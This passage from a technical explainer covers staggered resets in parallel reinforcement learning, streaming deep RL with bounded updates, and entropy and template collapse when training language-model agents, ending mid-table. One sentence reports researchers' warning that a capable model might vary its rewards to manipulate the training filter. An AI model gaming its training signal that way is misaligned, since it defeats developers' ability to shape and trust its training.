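All the copies start in block 1, so the first batch contains 2,560 transitions, all from block 1. The next batch comes entirely from block 2. Each batch covers one fortieth of the episode, and block 1 comes up again only 40 batches later. PPO makes 16 small changes to the network for each batch, so it makes 624 changes based on other blocks before it trains on block 1 again. Training lasts 150 batches, fewer than four passes through the episode.

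More copies would not help much. Suppose the ideal update would follow the average over the whole episode, but the batch comes from one slice. If the transitions within the slice are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared error of the batch average is

(slice average − episode average)² + σ²/(NK).

If the slice average is off by 1 and σ² is 25, the error is 1 + 0.01. Doubling the number of copies reduces the second term to 0.005 but leaves the first at 1. The formula for correlated samples in the Atari case leaves out the first term because it is derived for samples that all have the same mean.

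The errors from the 40 slices would cancel over a full cycle if the network hardly changed in the meantime. Smaller updates would therefore reduce the problem, but they would also slow learning.

### Starting the copies at different points

The remedy is to stagger the copies before training begins:

1. The program divides the copies into about H/K groups, where H is the length of an episode. The toy task has 40 groups of about 13 copies.
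2. It leaves one group at the start and advances the others by K, 2K, 3K steps and so on, using random actions or the untrained policy.
3. Training then proceeds as usual, and each group restarts when its own episode ends.

Every batch now contains about 64 transitions from each block. Over 40 updates the learner gets the same 2,560 transitions per block as before, but spread evenly over the batches.

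Bharthulwar and colleagues measured the effect in a harder version of the toy task, where a copy usually needs three correct actions to leave a block. When the copies restarted together, the critic's mean squared error rose above 80 at each mass restart, which came after 40, 80 and 120 updates. When the restarts were staggered, it never exceeded 2.5. These correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 1.6 points, on a task where a perfect agent's discounted return is about 43. One likely reason for the spikes is that the critic has just trained on late blocks, where little reward remains, and must suddenly predict returns from the start of an episode.

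The agent also forgot less when the restarts were staggered. Its accuracy on each block fell an average of 0.015 below its previous best, compared with 0.21 when the copies restarted together. As on the hill, the network lost a skill while training on data that did not exercise it, but here the relevant data was missing because of the restart schedule, not because of the agent's own success.

Bharthulwar and colleagues then varied the task. As episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, the synchronised agent got worse, but the staggered one did not. Starting episodes from slightly random blocks helped the synchronised agent only a little. It did best when copies could not leave a block without mastering it, since this forced it to practise early skills before it met later ones.

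Some simulators offered a form of staggering before this study, though the accompanying papers usually didn't mention it. *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands to handle objects, uses a simple version with 4,096 copies and episodes of 60 steps. At the start of training, the program sets each copy's step counter to a random number from 0 to 59. A copy whose counter starts at 45 restarts after 15 steps. The copies are soon at different points in their episodes, so a batch can include reaching, touching and lifting.

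Staggering spreads the copies across the time steps of an episode, but not necessarily across the stages of the task. A robot arm that has made 50 random movements is halfway through a 100-step episode, but it probably hasn't picked anything up. The training batches will include later stages of the task only once the policy can reach them.

### Results on robot tasks

Bharthulwar and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks with PPO, using ten random seeds. Staggering the restarts sped up learning or raised the final success rate on five of the six tasks, including stacking cubes and pushing a T-shaped block. It also helped on two robot-hand tasks that used 24,576 copies and SAPG, a method that trains several policies and pools their data.

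They tested run length in more detail on cube stacking, where an episode lasts 100 steps. Each figure below is an average over three seeds after at most 100 million training steps.

| Steps per copy between updates | Millions of steps to 75% success, restarting together | Millions of steps to 75% success, staggered | Final reward, restarting together | Final reward, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
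| 4 | Not reached | Not reached | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At 8 steps, staggering more than halved the data the agent needed. At 16 steps, where a batch covered about a sixth of the episode, the difference was within the variation between runs. At 32 steps there was no difference, and copies that restarted together earned the highest final reward in the table. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit of staggering on this task by collecting 16 steps from each copy per batch instead of 8.

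Staggering had a larger advantage in training time. The fastest staggered setting reached 75% success in about 15 minutes, and the fastest synchronised one in about 26. But these times are less reliable than the step counts. With runs of 16 steps, the synchronised agent took twice as long as the staggered one to complete nearly the same number of steps, and its times varied widely between seeds.

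Staggering the restarts also made it worthwhile to run more copies. When the copies restarted together, training on cube stacking stopped getting faster beyond about 1,024 copies, and a humanoid carrying a box learned much more slowly with 6,144. With staggering, training time on both tasks kept falling beyond 6,000 copies.

### When early failures spread the copies out

Humanoid walking was the only task where staggering made no difference. Its runs covered 64 of 1,000 steps, a smaller share than 8 of 100, so run length doesn't explain this result. Bharthulwar and colleagues suggest that the robots were already staggered because they fell and restarted at unpredictable times. Walking is also repetitive, so steps from the middle of an episode may look much like steps from the end. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

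Early failures can spread the copies out, and they do so faster when they are more common. Suppose each copy has a fixed chance of failing at every step of a 200-step episode and restarts at once when it fails. With a chance of 2%, fewer than 2% of the copies reach the end together. With a chance of 0.1%, about 82% do, and about 37% are still synchronized after five full episodes. Failures that all happen at the same moment do not spread the copies out, because the copies then restart together on a shorter cycle.

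In the robot-hand tasks, episodes often ended early because the hand dropped the object or succeeded, and the simulator also varied the physical conditions. Staggering the restarts still brought large gains, so failures alone may not be enough to spread them out.

### More copies or longer runs

A program that collects a fixed number of transitions per update can take a few steps from many copies or many steps from a few. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared 8 copies running 128 steps each with 128 copies running 8 steps each on ten Atari games. Both give 1,024 transitions per update. PPO scored higher with 128 copies.

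The wider batches also covered more of the game. Mayor and colleagues projected the collected data onto a two-dimensional map, divided the map into squares and found that data from more copies filled more squares. The data in wider batches is also less correlated. If neighbouring steps in a run have a correlation of 0.9 and the copies are independent, 128 runs of 8 steps are equivalent to about 166 independent samples, while 8 runs of 128 steps are equivalent to about 58.

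This need not contradict the warning about short runs. Atari games end at different times depending on how the agent plays, so the copies can reach different points in the game on their own. Mayor and colleagues did not test whether they did. In a simulator where every episode has the same length, shortening the runs could make each batch less varied even as the number of copies rises.

Extra copies also partly protected PPO from training too heavily on each batch. Doubling the number of passes over the data lowered its score, and doubling the number of copies restored it. More copies improved PQN only a little, although Gallici and colleagues had reported a clear benefit. Mayor and colleagues suspect that PPO gains more because it learns a policy directly instead of learning values.

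More copies can help even when they add no variety. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that stopped improving well below the best possible score. Their policies were still changing a great deal, but they kept jumping around a better policy without settling on it. Learning resumed immediately when the researchers held the new policy closer to earlier ones, so the network could still learn and the data were good enough.

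Adding copies has a similar effect in PPO. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of how to improve the policy. If the small updates stay the same size and the program makes more of them per batch, it also keeps the policy close to the same earlier version for longer. On a varied set of two-dimensional physics puzzles, agents with standard settings stopped improving before ten billion steps. When Beukman and colleagues used more than a million copies, agents improved steadily up to a trillion steps.

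Other researchers give each group of copies a different policy. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, note that a single policy produces similar behaviour in tens of thousands of copies, so adding more brings diminishing returns. They build on SAPG, in which a leader learns from its own data and from several followers. The program weights each follower's action by the probability that the leader would have chosen it, divided by the probability that the follower would. If w̃ᵢ is the weight of sample i as a share of the total, the samples are worth about

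1/(w̃₁² + w̃₂² + …)

equally weighted ones. Four samples with equal weights count as four. If one has a weight of 3.7 and the others 0.1 each, the four together are worth about 1.2. Followers that behave too differently therefore contribute little and can make training unstable. Shitanda and colleagues keep them close to the leader but reward them for behaving differently from one another. On several robot tasks, this learned faster than SAPG and reached better final results.

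Running thousands of copies would not help the novice in the corridor with a prize of 100. A single attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a success would push the policy in the right direction. But if 2,048 copies try, their average return will be within a few points of −195, so the pit will almost always have the higher return. Staggering the copies with random moves would not help either, since about 94% of them would fall into the pit within 200 steps. The copies would have to start at different places in the corridor, including some close enough to the goal for a novice to reach it.

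## An agent that learns from one unshuffled stream

A replay memory and a set of staggered parallel copies both mix an agent's data before the agent learns from the data. Researchers commonly believed that deep reinforcement learning needed such mixing to be stable and to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) tested this belief in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* with *streaming* agents, which use each transition once, as it arrives, and then discard it.

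Q-learning and other early methods worked this way, mostly with tables or simple linear formulas. Streaming is useful for small devices and for data that shouldn't be stored. In a later revision of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues trained a streaming agent on a version of Pong using a 4.5-centimetre circuit board. The agent keeps about 70 KB of data from one step to the next, whereas storing a million frames would take about 1 GB.

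### The stream barrier

Elsayed and colleagues call the instability and failure of deep networks in this setting the *stream barrier*. To demonstrate it, they cut the memory and batch of three standard methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) to a single transition. The one-sample DQN quickly failed in every Atari game they tried. They also ran older streaming methods with neural networks. One of these, an actor-critic method, still diverged on simulated robots when they lowered its step size to one hundred-billionth.

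One graph in the paper gives a method a score of zero if any of its runs diverged, which makes the failures look more complete than they were. The later revision scores each run separately and picks the best of 30 settings for each weakened method on each task. The failures remained, and the older actor-critic method diverged on 35 of 50 control tasks. But neither the one-sample DQN nor older streaming Q-learning failed on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

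Elsayed and colleagues attribute the barrier to variation between successive updates. A batch averages many gradients, each of which is the direction in which a single transition would move the weights. In a stream, successive gradients can point in different directions, and observations and rewards keep changing, so a step size that suits one update may be far too large for the next.

### How far one update may go

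The most important part of their remedy is a limit on the size of each update. Let δ be the error in the agent's estimate for a transition before an update, and δ₊ the error for the same transition afterwards. The *effective step size* is

ξ = (δ − δ₊)/δ.

If ξ = 0.1, the update removes a tenth of the error. If ξ is above 1, the update overshoots, so an estimate that was too high becomes too low, or the reverse.

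A program could try an update, calculate ξ and shrink the step until ξ was small enough, but every attempt would need another calculation through the network. Elsayed and colleagues replace this search with a formula that they call overshooting-bounded gradient descent, or ObGD:

α′ = min(α, 1 / (κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁)).

Here α is the ordinary step size, usually 1, and κ is a safety factor, 2 for the value network and 3 for the policy network. The list z holds one number for each weight, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. For now, z is the gradient of the current estimate. The program then adds α′δz to the weights.

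The two-state network from the Atari case shows the effect. It has a single weight w and estimates the value of state B as 2w, but the correct value is 0. If w = 10, the estimate is 20, so the error δ is −20, and the gradient of the estimate with respect to w is 2.

- With a step size of 1, the weight changes by −20 × 2 = −40 and becomes −30. The estimate is now −60, three times as far from the truth as before, and ξ = 4.
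- With the limit, α′ = 1/(2 × 20 × 2) = 1/80. The weight changes by −0.5 and becomes 9.5. The estimate falls to 19, and ξ = 0.05.

More generally, the formula keeps the sum of the absolute weight changes in one update, α′|δ|‖z‖₁, at or below 1/κ. With κ = 2, one transition can move the value network's weights by at most 0.5 in total, however large δ is.

In the same example, the limit can also stop the agent from learning. The step from A to B pushes w up, and the step out of B pushes it down. At w = 10 both errors are larger than 1 in size, so the limit makes the two steps equally large, and w goes from 10 to 10.5 and back to 10 in every episode. If w starts at 1, it reaches the correct value of 0 after ten episodes. The limit prevents runaway growth in both cases, but the agent learns properly only when typical errors are about 1 or smaller.

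Elsayed and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the network's gradients differ little between one state and the next. They justify this assumption by the closeness of successive states, so the formula relies on neighbouring samples being alike.

The later revision replaces ObGD, because its limit covers the whole network at once. In a network with a million equally active weights, each weight can move only a millionth of the total. The new optimiser gives each weight its own limit:

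v ← max(βv, |δz|), change in weight = α δz / v.

Since v is never smaller than |δz|, no weight moves by more than α in one step. With β = 0.99995, v takes about 13,900 steps to halve, so a large update shrinks later ones for a long time. RMSProp, a widely used optimiser, divides by a running average instead. If that average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, a large gradient after a long quiet period can move a weight by almost 32 times the nominal step size.

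### Traces, sparse weights and normalised signals

Discarding each transition makes it harder to pass a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it. Elsayed and colleagues use *eligibility traces*, an idea from the 1980s. Instead of only the current gradient, z becomes a fading sum of recent ones:

z ← γλz + (gradient of the current estimate).

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, each gradient is multiplied by 0.792 at every step, so a gradient from ten steps ago keeps about 10% of its weight. An unexpected reward then changes the estimates for the last several states at once. To do this, the agent stores a single list of numbers and no past transitions. The program clears the list when an episode ends. The Q-learning version also clears it when the agent takes an action other than the one it rates highest.

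Traces make instability worse when nothing limits the updates. Neighbouring states often have similar gradients, which add up in the trace, so correlated samples can enlarge the updates. If the gradient stayed exactly the same, the trace would grow to nearly five times the gradient's size. ObGD divides by the size of the trace, z, so its limit tightens as the trace grows.

Another ingredient, *sparse initialisation*, sets most of the weights into each unit, such as 90%, to zero at the start of training. An update for one kind of situation then interferes less with the estimates for others. The first version zeroed the same share of weights in every layer, which can fail in small networks. If the first layer has ten inputs and the share is 95%, rounding up zeros all ten weights into each unit, so no input reaches the network at the start. The later revision distributes the nonzero weights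 more carefully.

The remaining techniques keep the observations and the network's internal signals in a steady range. The program normalises each observation with a running mean and standard deviation, which it can update without storing past observations. Within the network, layer normalisation gives the signals entering each layer's units a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changes in earlier layers don't shift the range that later layers receive.

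The program also divides rewards by the running standard deviation of their discounted sum, but doesn't subtract a mean. As with the pendulum, subtracting a constant could make dying attractive in tasks that the agent can end early.

### Scores against batch methods

In one comparison, the streaming actor-critic agent with these changes and a single set of hyperparameters beat the one-sample versions of PPO and SAC on all four simulated robot tasks. On three of the four, it also learned from less data than ordinary PPO. In runs of 20 million steps, PPO got worse on every task and SAC diverged on two simulated dog tasks, while the streaming agent kept improving. On Atari, streaming Q-learning outperformed DQN in 9 games and did worse in 6.

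The later revision covers many more tasks, and its results on control are less favourable. The table shows its results for two further streaming agents that use the same remedy. A score of 0 equals random play, and 1 equals the best average any method in the comparison reached on that task. Each figure is the median over tasks.

| Method | 58 Atari games | 50 control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming with the remedy | 0.975 | 0.519 |
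| Older streaming method | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| Batch method cut to one sample | DQN: below 0.001 | SAC: 0.044, PPO: 0.072 |
| Batch method with its usual data | DQN: 0.662 | Better of SAC and PPO: 1.000 |

The last figure slightly overstates how well batch learning did, because it uses the better of SAC and PPO on each task. Even so, streaming reached only about half of the best score on a typical control task. On Atari, streaming did better than DQN, but DQN dates from 2015 and later batch methods score far higher. The methods also differed in more than their use of data. For example, the one-sample DQN kept only the sign of each reward, while the streaming agents also used its size.

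### Which ingredients matter

Elsayed and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the streaming actor-critic agent in the first version.

| Ingredient removed | Problem it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on updates (replaced by Adam) | Occasional very large updates | No longer improved |
| Observation and reward scaling | Inputs and errors of very different sizes | No longer improved |
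| Layer normalisation | Shifting signals inside the network | Much worse, especially on two robots |
| Sparse initial weights | Interference between situations | Learned more slowly |
| Eligibility traces | Slow spread of credit | Did worse |

Adam, the replacement optimiser in the first row, is the standard choice in deep learning, and the researchers had tuned it well. This row is the paper's strongest evidence about correlation, because both agents learned from consecutive samples and only the one with limited updates could improve. But the limit was not enough by itself, since an agent that had it but didn't scale its data also failed. The two-state example suggests that this is partly because the limit treats all large errors alike.

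### Learning more from each frame

A stable streaming agent still gets only one update from each transition. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) tries to help the agent learn more from each transition by adding a second training task, taken from the Atari agent SPR. The network learns to predict its internal description of the next five states, which should teach it how the game works even when there is no reward.

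They expected the similarity of neighbouring frames to destabilise this second task. Their remedy is to remove from each new gradient g the part that repeats the running average m of earlier ones:

g̃ = g − ((g · m)/(m · m)) m.

If m = (1, 0) and g = (3, 1), removing the part of g that lies along m leaves (0, 1). The program does this for the second task but not for the reinforcement learning updates.

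They tested it on 26 Atari games for 40 million frames each. The scores below exclude the best and worst quarters of the results, and a score of 1 is human level. QRC is another streaming method. The DQN here has the normalisation and traces described above but no limit on its updates.

| Agent | Alone | With prediction task | With repeated part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRC | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
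| Streaming Q-learning with ObGD | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.22 | Not reported |

Removing the repeated part barely changed the Atari scores, although it helped QRC more on MinAtar. In streaming Q-learning, updates from the prediction task and the reinforcement learning task often pushed the shared weights in opposite directions. When Nilaksh and colleagues also removed the part of the prediction update that lay along the reinforcement learning update, the score rose to 0.37. Conflict between the two tasks therefore explains the failure better than correlation does.

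Nilaksh and colleagues also gave the streaming DQN a memory of five transitions, and its score rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. Five neighbouring transitions are nearly identical, so this result is weak evidence of what a large, shuffled memory would add. After 100 million frames, the best agent reached 0.80, still below human level. The prediction task makes each step slower, and they have not tested it on continuous control.

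### Robots that adapt after a change

An agent that learns at every step might adapt quickly when its surroundings change. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, studied this in simulation. They first trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal using PPO with many parallel copies. Then they switched to streaming, gave the robot 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, and suddenly changed the task. One leg stopped responding, the goals moved to one side, or the floor became slippery. (The paper gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8, which no real floor could have.)

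They measured success every 10,000 steps for the next 1.5 million. The "limited updates" columns show the ObGD variant that peaked highest on each task, and the PPO column shows the better of two versions.

| Change | Before adapting | Streaming with Adam, peak | Streaming with limited updates, peak | Streaming with limited updates, average | Batch PPO, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 6% | 19% | 97% | 75% | 49% |
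| Moved goals | 0% | 11% | 85% | 44% | 9% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 3% | 68% | 28% | 4% |

The optimiser, rather than streaming itself, may account for most of the difference in adaptation between streaming and batch learning. Batch PPO used Adam, and streaming with Adam did no better than PPO overall. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test a batch method with limited updates. The robots were also less dependable than the peaks suggest, because each peak is the best of about 150 tests in a run.

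Streaming was weaker at handling objects. A robot arm had to push a cube to a goal that had moved, and the best agent reached 78% success before all the agents fell to about 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints had to carry a box between tables, and its success rate rose from 8% to 25% at best. The default settings that had worked for walking made every agent unstable here, even before the change, so the researchers had to tune the safety factor κ.

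### Stable learning from narrow experience

These experiments show that a deep network can learn from correlated samples without becoming unstable. Correlated samples do harm when the learner's updates are badly scaled, for instance when similar gradients pile up or a new scene produces a huge error after a quiet period. Shuffling reduces this danger by averaging unlike samples, and limiting and normalising the updates also reduces it. Nobody in these studies trained the same streaming agent on both shuffled and unshuffled data, so we don't know how much the correlation still slows its learning.

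DQN's memory also kept old situations in the data, which a streaming agent cannot do. Sparse weights and small updates may slow forgetting, but none of these papers tested an agent on a rare danger like the cliff on the hill. The closest evidence is an experiment in the later revision by Elsayed and colleagues, in which the floor under a four-legged robot switched between high and low friction every two million steps. The streaming agent recovered after the changes and improved as the conditions repeated. SAC did not match this with any of seven memory sizes, from one transition to a million. But the old conditions in that experiment returned on a schedule, and an agent that avoids the cliff may not fall again until it has forgotten the danger.

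A streaming agent also can't learn about places it never visits. In the corridor with a prize of 100, it could learn from repeated deaths that the pit is worth exactly −1, and keep choosing it. One lucky walk to the goal, which the agent would use once and discard, would teach it little about the early steps. With λ = 0.8 and no discounting, the first of the fifty steps receives about one 56,000th of the credit that the last step does. In the Q-learning version, the first step would probably receive none, because an agent that still prefers the pit has to act against its own estimates to reach the goal, and each such action clears the trace.

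## Language-model agents that collapse into one way of answering

The streaming agents learned from one transition at a time. Programs that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many complete answers before each update, yet the models can still settle on a single way of answering. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Researchers often train these models on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

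### Eight answers to one question

A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, has no critic. It judges each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes several answers, for example eight, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program gives each answer a score R, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
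3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, A = (R − group average) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38.

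| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 2% of the time, like the novice in the corridor, fails all eight attempts in about 85% of its groups.

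Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every answer's score. A penalty for each turn or extra token still matters, because answers differ in length. Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a tiny penalty a large effect. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the program takes 0.01 off seven of them for being too long. The short wrong answer then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among eight would get.

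### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained language models as agents that reason in writing before they act. They used four tasks:

- In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two slot-machine arms with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing.
- In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target in a small grid. It can't pull the box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Each action costs 0.1 and solving the puzzle earns 10.
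- In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice with holes in it. A move goes the intended way only one time in three, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.
- In WebShop, it searches a simulated shopping site for a product that matches a request.

The models were small, with half a billion parameters for the first three tasks and three billion for WebShop. In each round, the agent played 16 episodes from each of eight starting states, with at most five turns per episode. The researchers tried both GRPO and PPO, which uses a critic.

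On Bandit and Sokoban, scores rose at first and later collapsed. PPO lasted longer than GRPO on these two tasks, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. Both methods worked on WebShop, perhaps because the model's prior knowledge of language and shopping led to high rewards from the start.

Before training, the Bandit agent gave varied reasons for its choices. In one answer it associated Dragon with strength and reliability, and in another it guessed that Phoenix would give higher rewards. After 150 rounds, its sample answers were nearly identical, stating that it intended to pick Dragon and would therefore pick it. Wang and colleagues call this the *echo trap*. The agent trains on its own answers, and training reinforces whichever pattern of reasoning happened to earn a reward.

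Choosing Dragon is the right decision because it earns an average reward of 0.25. Those answers no longer included reasoning, which the reward never required, but they still made the better choice. Always choosing Phoenix would trap the agent under GRPO. If all 16 answers chose it, each would earn 0.15, every advantage would be zero, and the agent could never learn from the rewards that Dragon earns more.

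Unequal rewards don't guarantee useful learning either. If all 16 answers choose Dragon, about four win by luck and get an advantage of +1.73, while the other twelve get −0.58. The update then favours whatever wording happened to be in those four.

Wang and colleagues looked for warning signs, including the spread of rewards within a group and a spike in the gradient norm, which measures the size of a proposed update. The table gives the approximate training step at which each event occurred with PPO.

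| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest at 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses at 10 | Collapses at 10 | 110 |

The spread signaled collapse 50 steps ahead on Frozen Lake but gave no early warning on Sokoban. Once the gradient spiked, the agents were unlikely to recover. Entropy often rose rapidly or changed erratically when agents collapsed, whereas it declined steadily when they learned successfully.

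A separate test suggests that the Sokoban agents were stuck in a policy far worse than one a model could learn. Wang and colleagues trained a model to copy 1,000 solutions from a search program, and it solved 74.6% of puzzles, while reinforcement learning with their remedies reached 20.3%. The better policy also scores higher under the written reward, because solving a puzzle earns much more than failing. On Frozen Lake, copying reached 23% and reinforcement learning 21.8%, so that task offers no such evidence.

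### Keeping the questions with mixed results

The main remedy in *RAGEN* is to rank starting states by how much the rewards of their episodes vary, and to train only on those with the most variation. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of states delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it for the whole run. The filtering helped GRPO less. Wang and colleagues keep the top 25% by default but warn that such heavy filtering may not suit every task.

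They also found that agents generalised better with more starting states and fewer episodes from each. Agents trained on Sokoban solved 21.5% of Frozen Lake tests with four episodes per state, 18.0% with 32 and 12.5% with one. On Sokoban itself, the number of episodes per state made almost no difference. Each figure comes from 256 tests, so a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

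### Varied wording that ignores the question

A later paper from the same project found that an agent can keep varying its reasoning and still stop responding to the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. They separate two kinds of variety using a standard identity:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z).

Here X is the question and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies overall, H(Z | X) measures how much it varies when the question stays the same, and the *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures how much it depends on the question.

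Suppose there are four equally common questions. One model has a different, suitable line of reasoning for each question and always uses it. Another picks one of the same four lines at random, whatever the question. Both have a total variety of 2 bits, but the first model has H(Z | X) = 0 and I(X; Z) = 2, while the second has H(Z | X) = 2 and I(X; Z) = 0. Researchers who monitor only entropy, which corresponds to H(Z | X), would conclude that the second model is healthier, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the question.

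Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues used a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, the program calculates how likely the model would be to write it in reply to each question in the batch. It then checks whether that likelihood is highest for the question the model was actually answering. With 64 questions, a model that ignores the questions would pass 1.6% of the time. During training, accuracy on this test fell well before the agent's success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

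Their explanation begins with equal rewards. For a given question, the part of the update that comes from rewards is at most

C × √(variance of the rewards),

where C doesn't depend on the rewards. Many training programs add an entropy bonus, which favours varied wording, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. These two terms pushed about equally hard on every question. When an agent's attempts at a question all earn nearly the same, the two terms dominate the update, and neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the question. The entropy bonus, a standard cure for narrow behaviour, can therefore contribute to this kind of collapse.

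To test this, they sorted Sokoban puzzles by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two quarters with the most variance had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two.

One remedy is to keep questions in order of variance, highest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. If eight questions have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, a share of 90% keeps only the first two. Unlike a fixed quota, this rule keeps fewer questions when only a few are informative.

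| Filtering on Sokoban | Success | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Best and worst attempts at every puzzle | 16.8% | 0.20 |
| Puzzles with high reward variance | 23.6% | 1.80 |

The middle row fits the theory poorly because success rose while the reasoning depended far less on the puzzle. Over many runs, mutual information had only a moderate rank correlation with success (0.39), though entropy's was weaker and negative (−0.11 to −0.14).

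Filtering raised the average over four tasks for every algorithm and model size tested, but some individual results fell, including the best success rate on Frozen Lake with GRPO, which dropped by 3 points. The advantage disappeared when 80% or more of the environment's behaviour was random, since luck can make rewards vary as much as skill does. Wang and colleagues also warn that a capable model might learn to vary its rewards to influence the filter.

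### Trading variety for accuracy

Single-turn training on mathematics and code can also narrow a model's choices, which lowers its policy entropy. Policy entropy is the sum of −p log p over the possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability. It is 1.39 for four equally likely tokens, but 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without measures to prevent it, entropy always fell sharply at the start and then drifted towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Entropy declined even though the researchers had already dropped questions on which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect.

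They fitted a curve to the results:

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is the score on held-out questions, H is the entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model scores 33% at an entropy of 1 and 44% at 0.5. At zero it reaches its ceiling of 50%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for score, and that further training achieves little once the entropy runs out.

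The curve fits well with only two coefficients, but that doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned most of what it can from its training questions would also become more certain and stop improving. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) leaves open whether there is a direct causal link.

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. A model calculates a raw score, or *logit*, for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. For a small update,

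change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, change in logit),

where Cov is the covariance, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It is positive when the update mainly raises tokens that are already likely.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.500. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.478, while raising the unlikely token's logit by the same amount increases it to 0.522. Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if the model already gave it a high probability and raises entropy if the model gave it a low one. The first case is more common because a reasonably good model is usually right when it is confident. In the experiments, the covariance shrank during training but stayed mostly positive.

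Penalties for wrong answers can make a model's choice of tokens more varied. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that updates with negative advantages tend to raise entropy, because making a likely token less likely shifts probability to the others.

### Giving unlikely tokens room to grow

PPO and GRPO limit each update using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio passes 1 + ε, training on that batch stops pushing the probability up. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%. A token already at 90% never reaches the limit, because even rising to 100% would multiply its probability by only about 1.11.

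*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *clip-higher*, which sets separate limits on how much a token's probability can rise or fall in each batch. *RAGEN* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. A token that hit the upper limit in every batch would need about 16 batches to climb from 1% to 50%, compared with 22 under the old limit of 0.2. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed one limit at a time in tests on mathematics. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

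DAPO also keeps sampling until every question in the batch has both right and wrong answers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that questions the model always or never solves give it nothing to learn from. Another change gives every token equal weight, whether it comes from a long or a short answer.

Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method ignores a small random selection of high-covariance tokens in each update. KL-Cov lets the tokens with the highest covariance contribute but penalises changes to their probabilities. The results below come from *Recipe* (2025), a guide the researchers wrote for the verl training library. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is an easier test.

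| Method, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Published average of seven tests |
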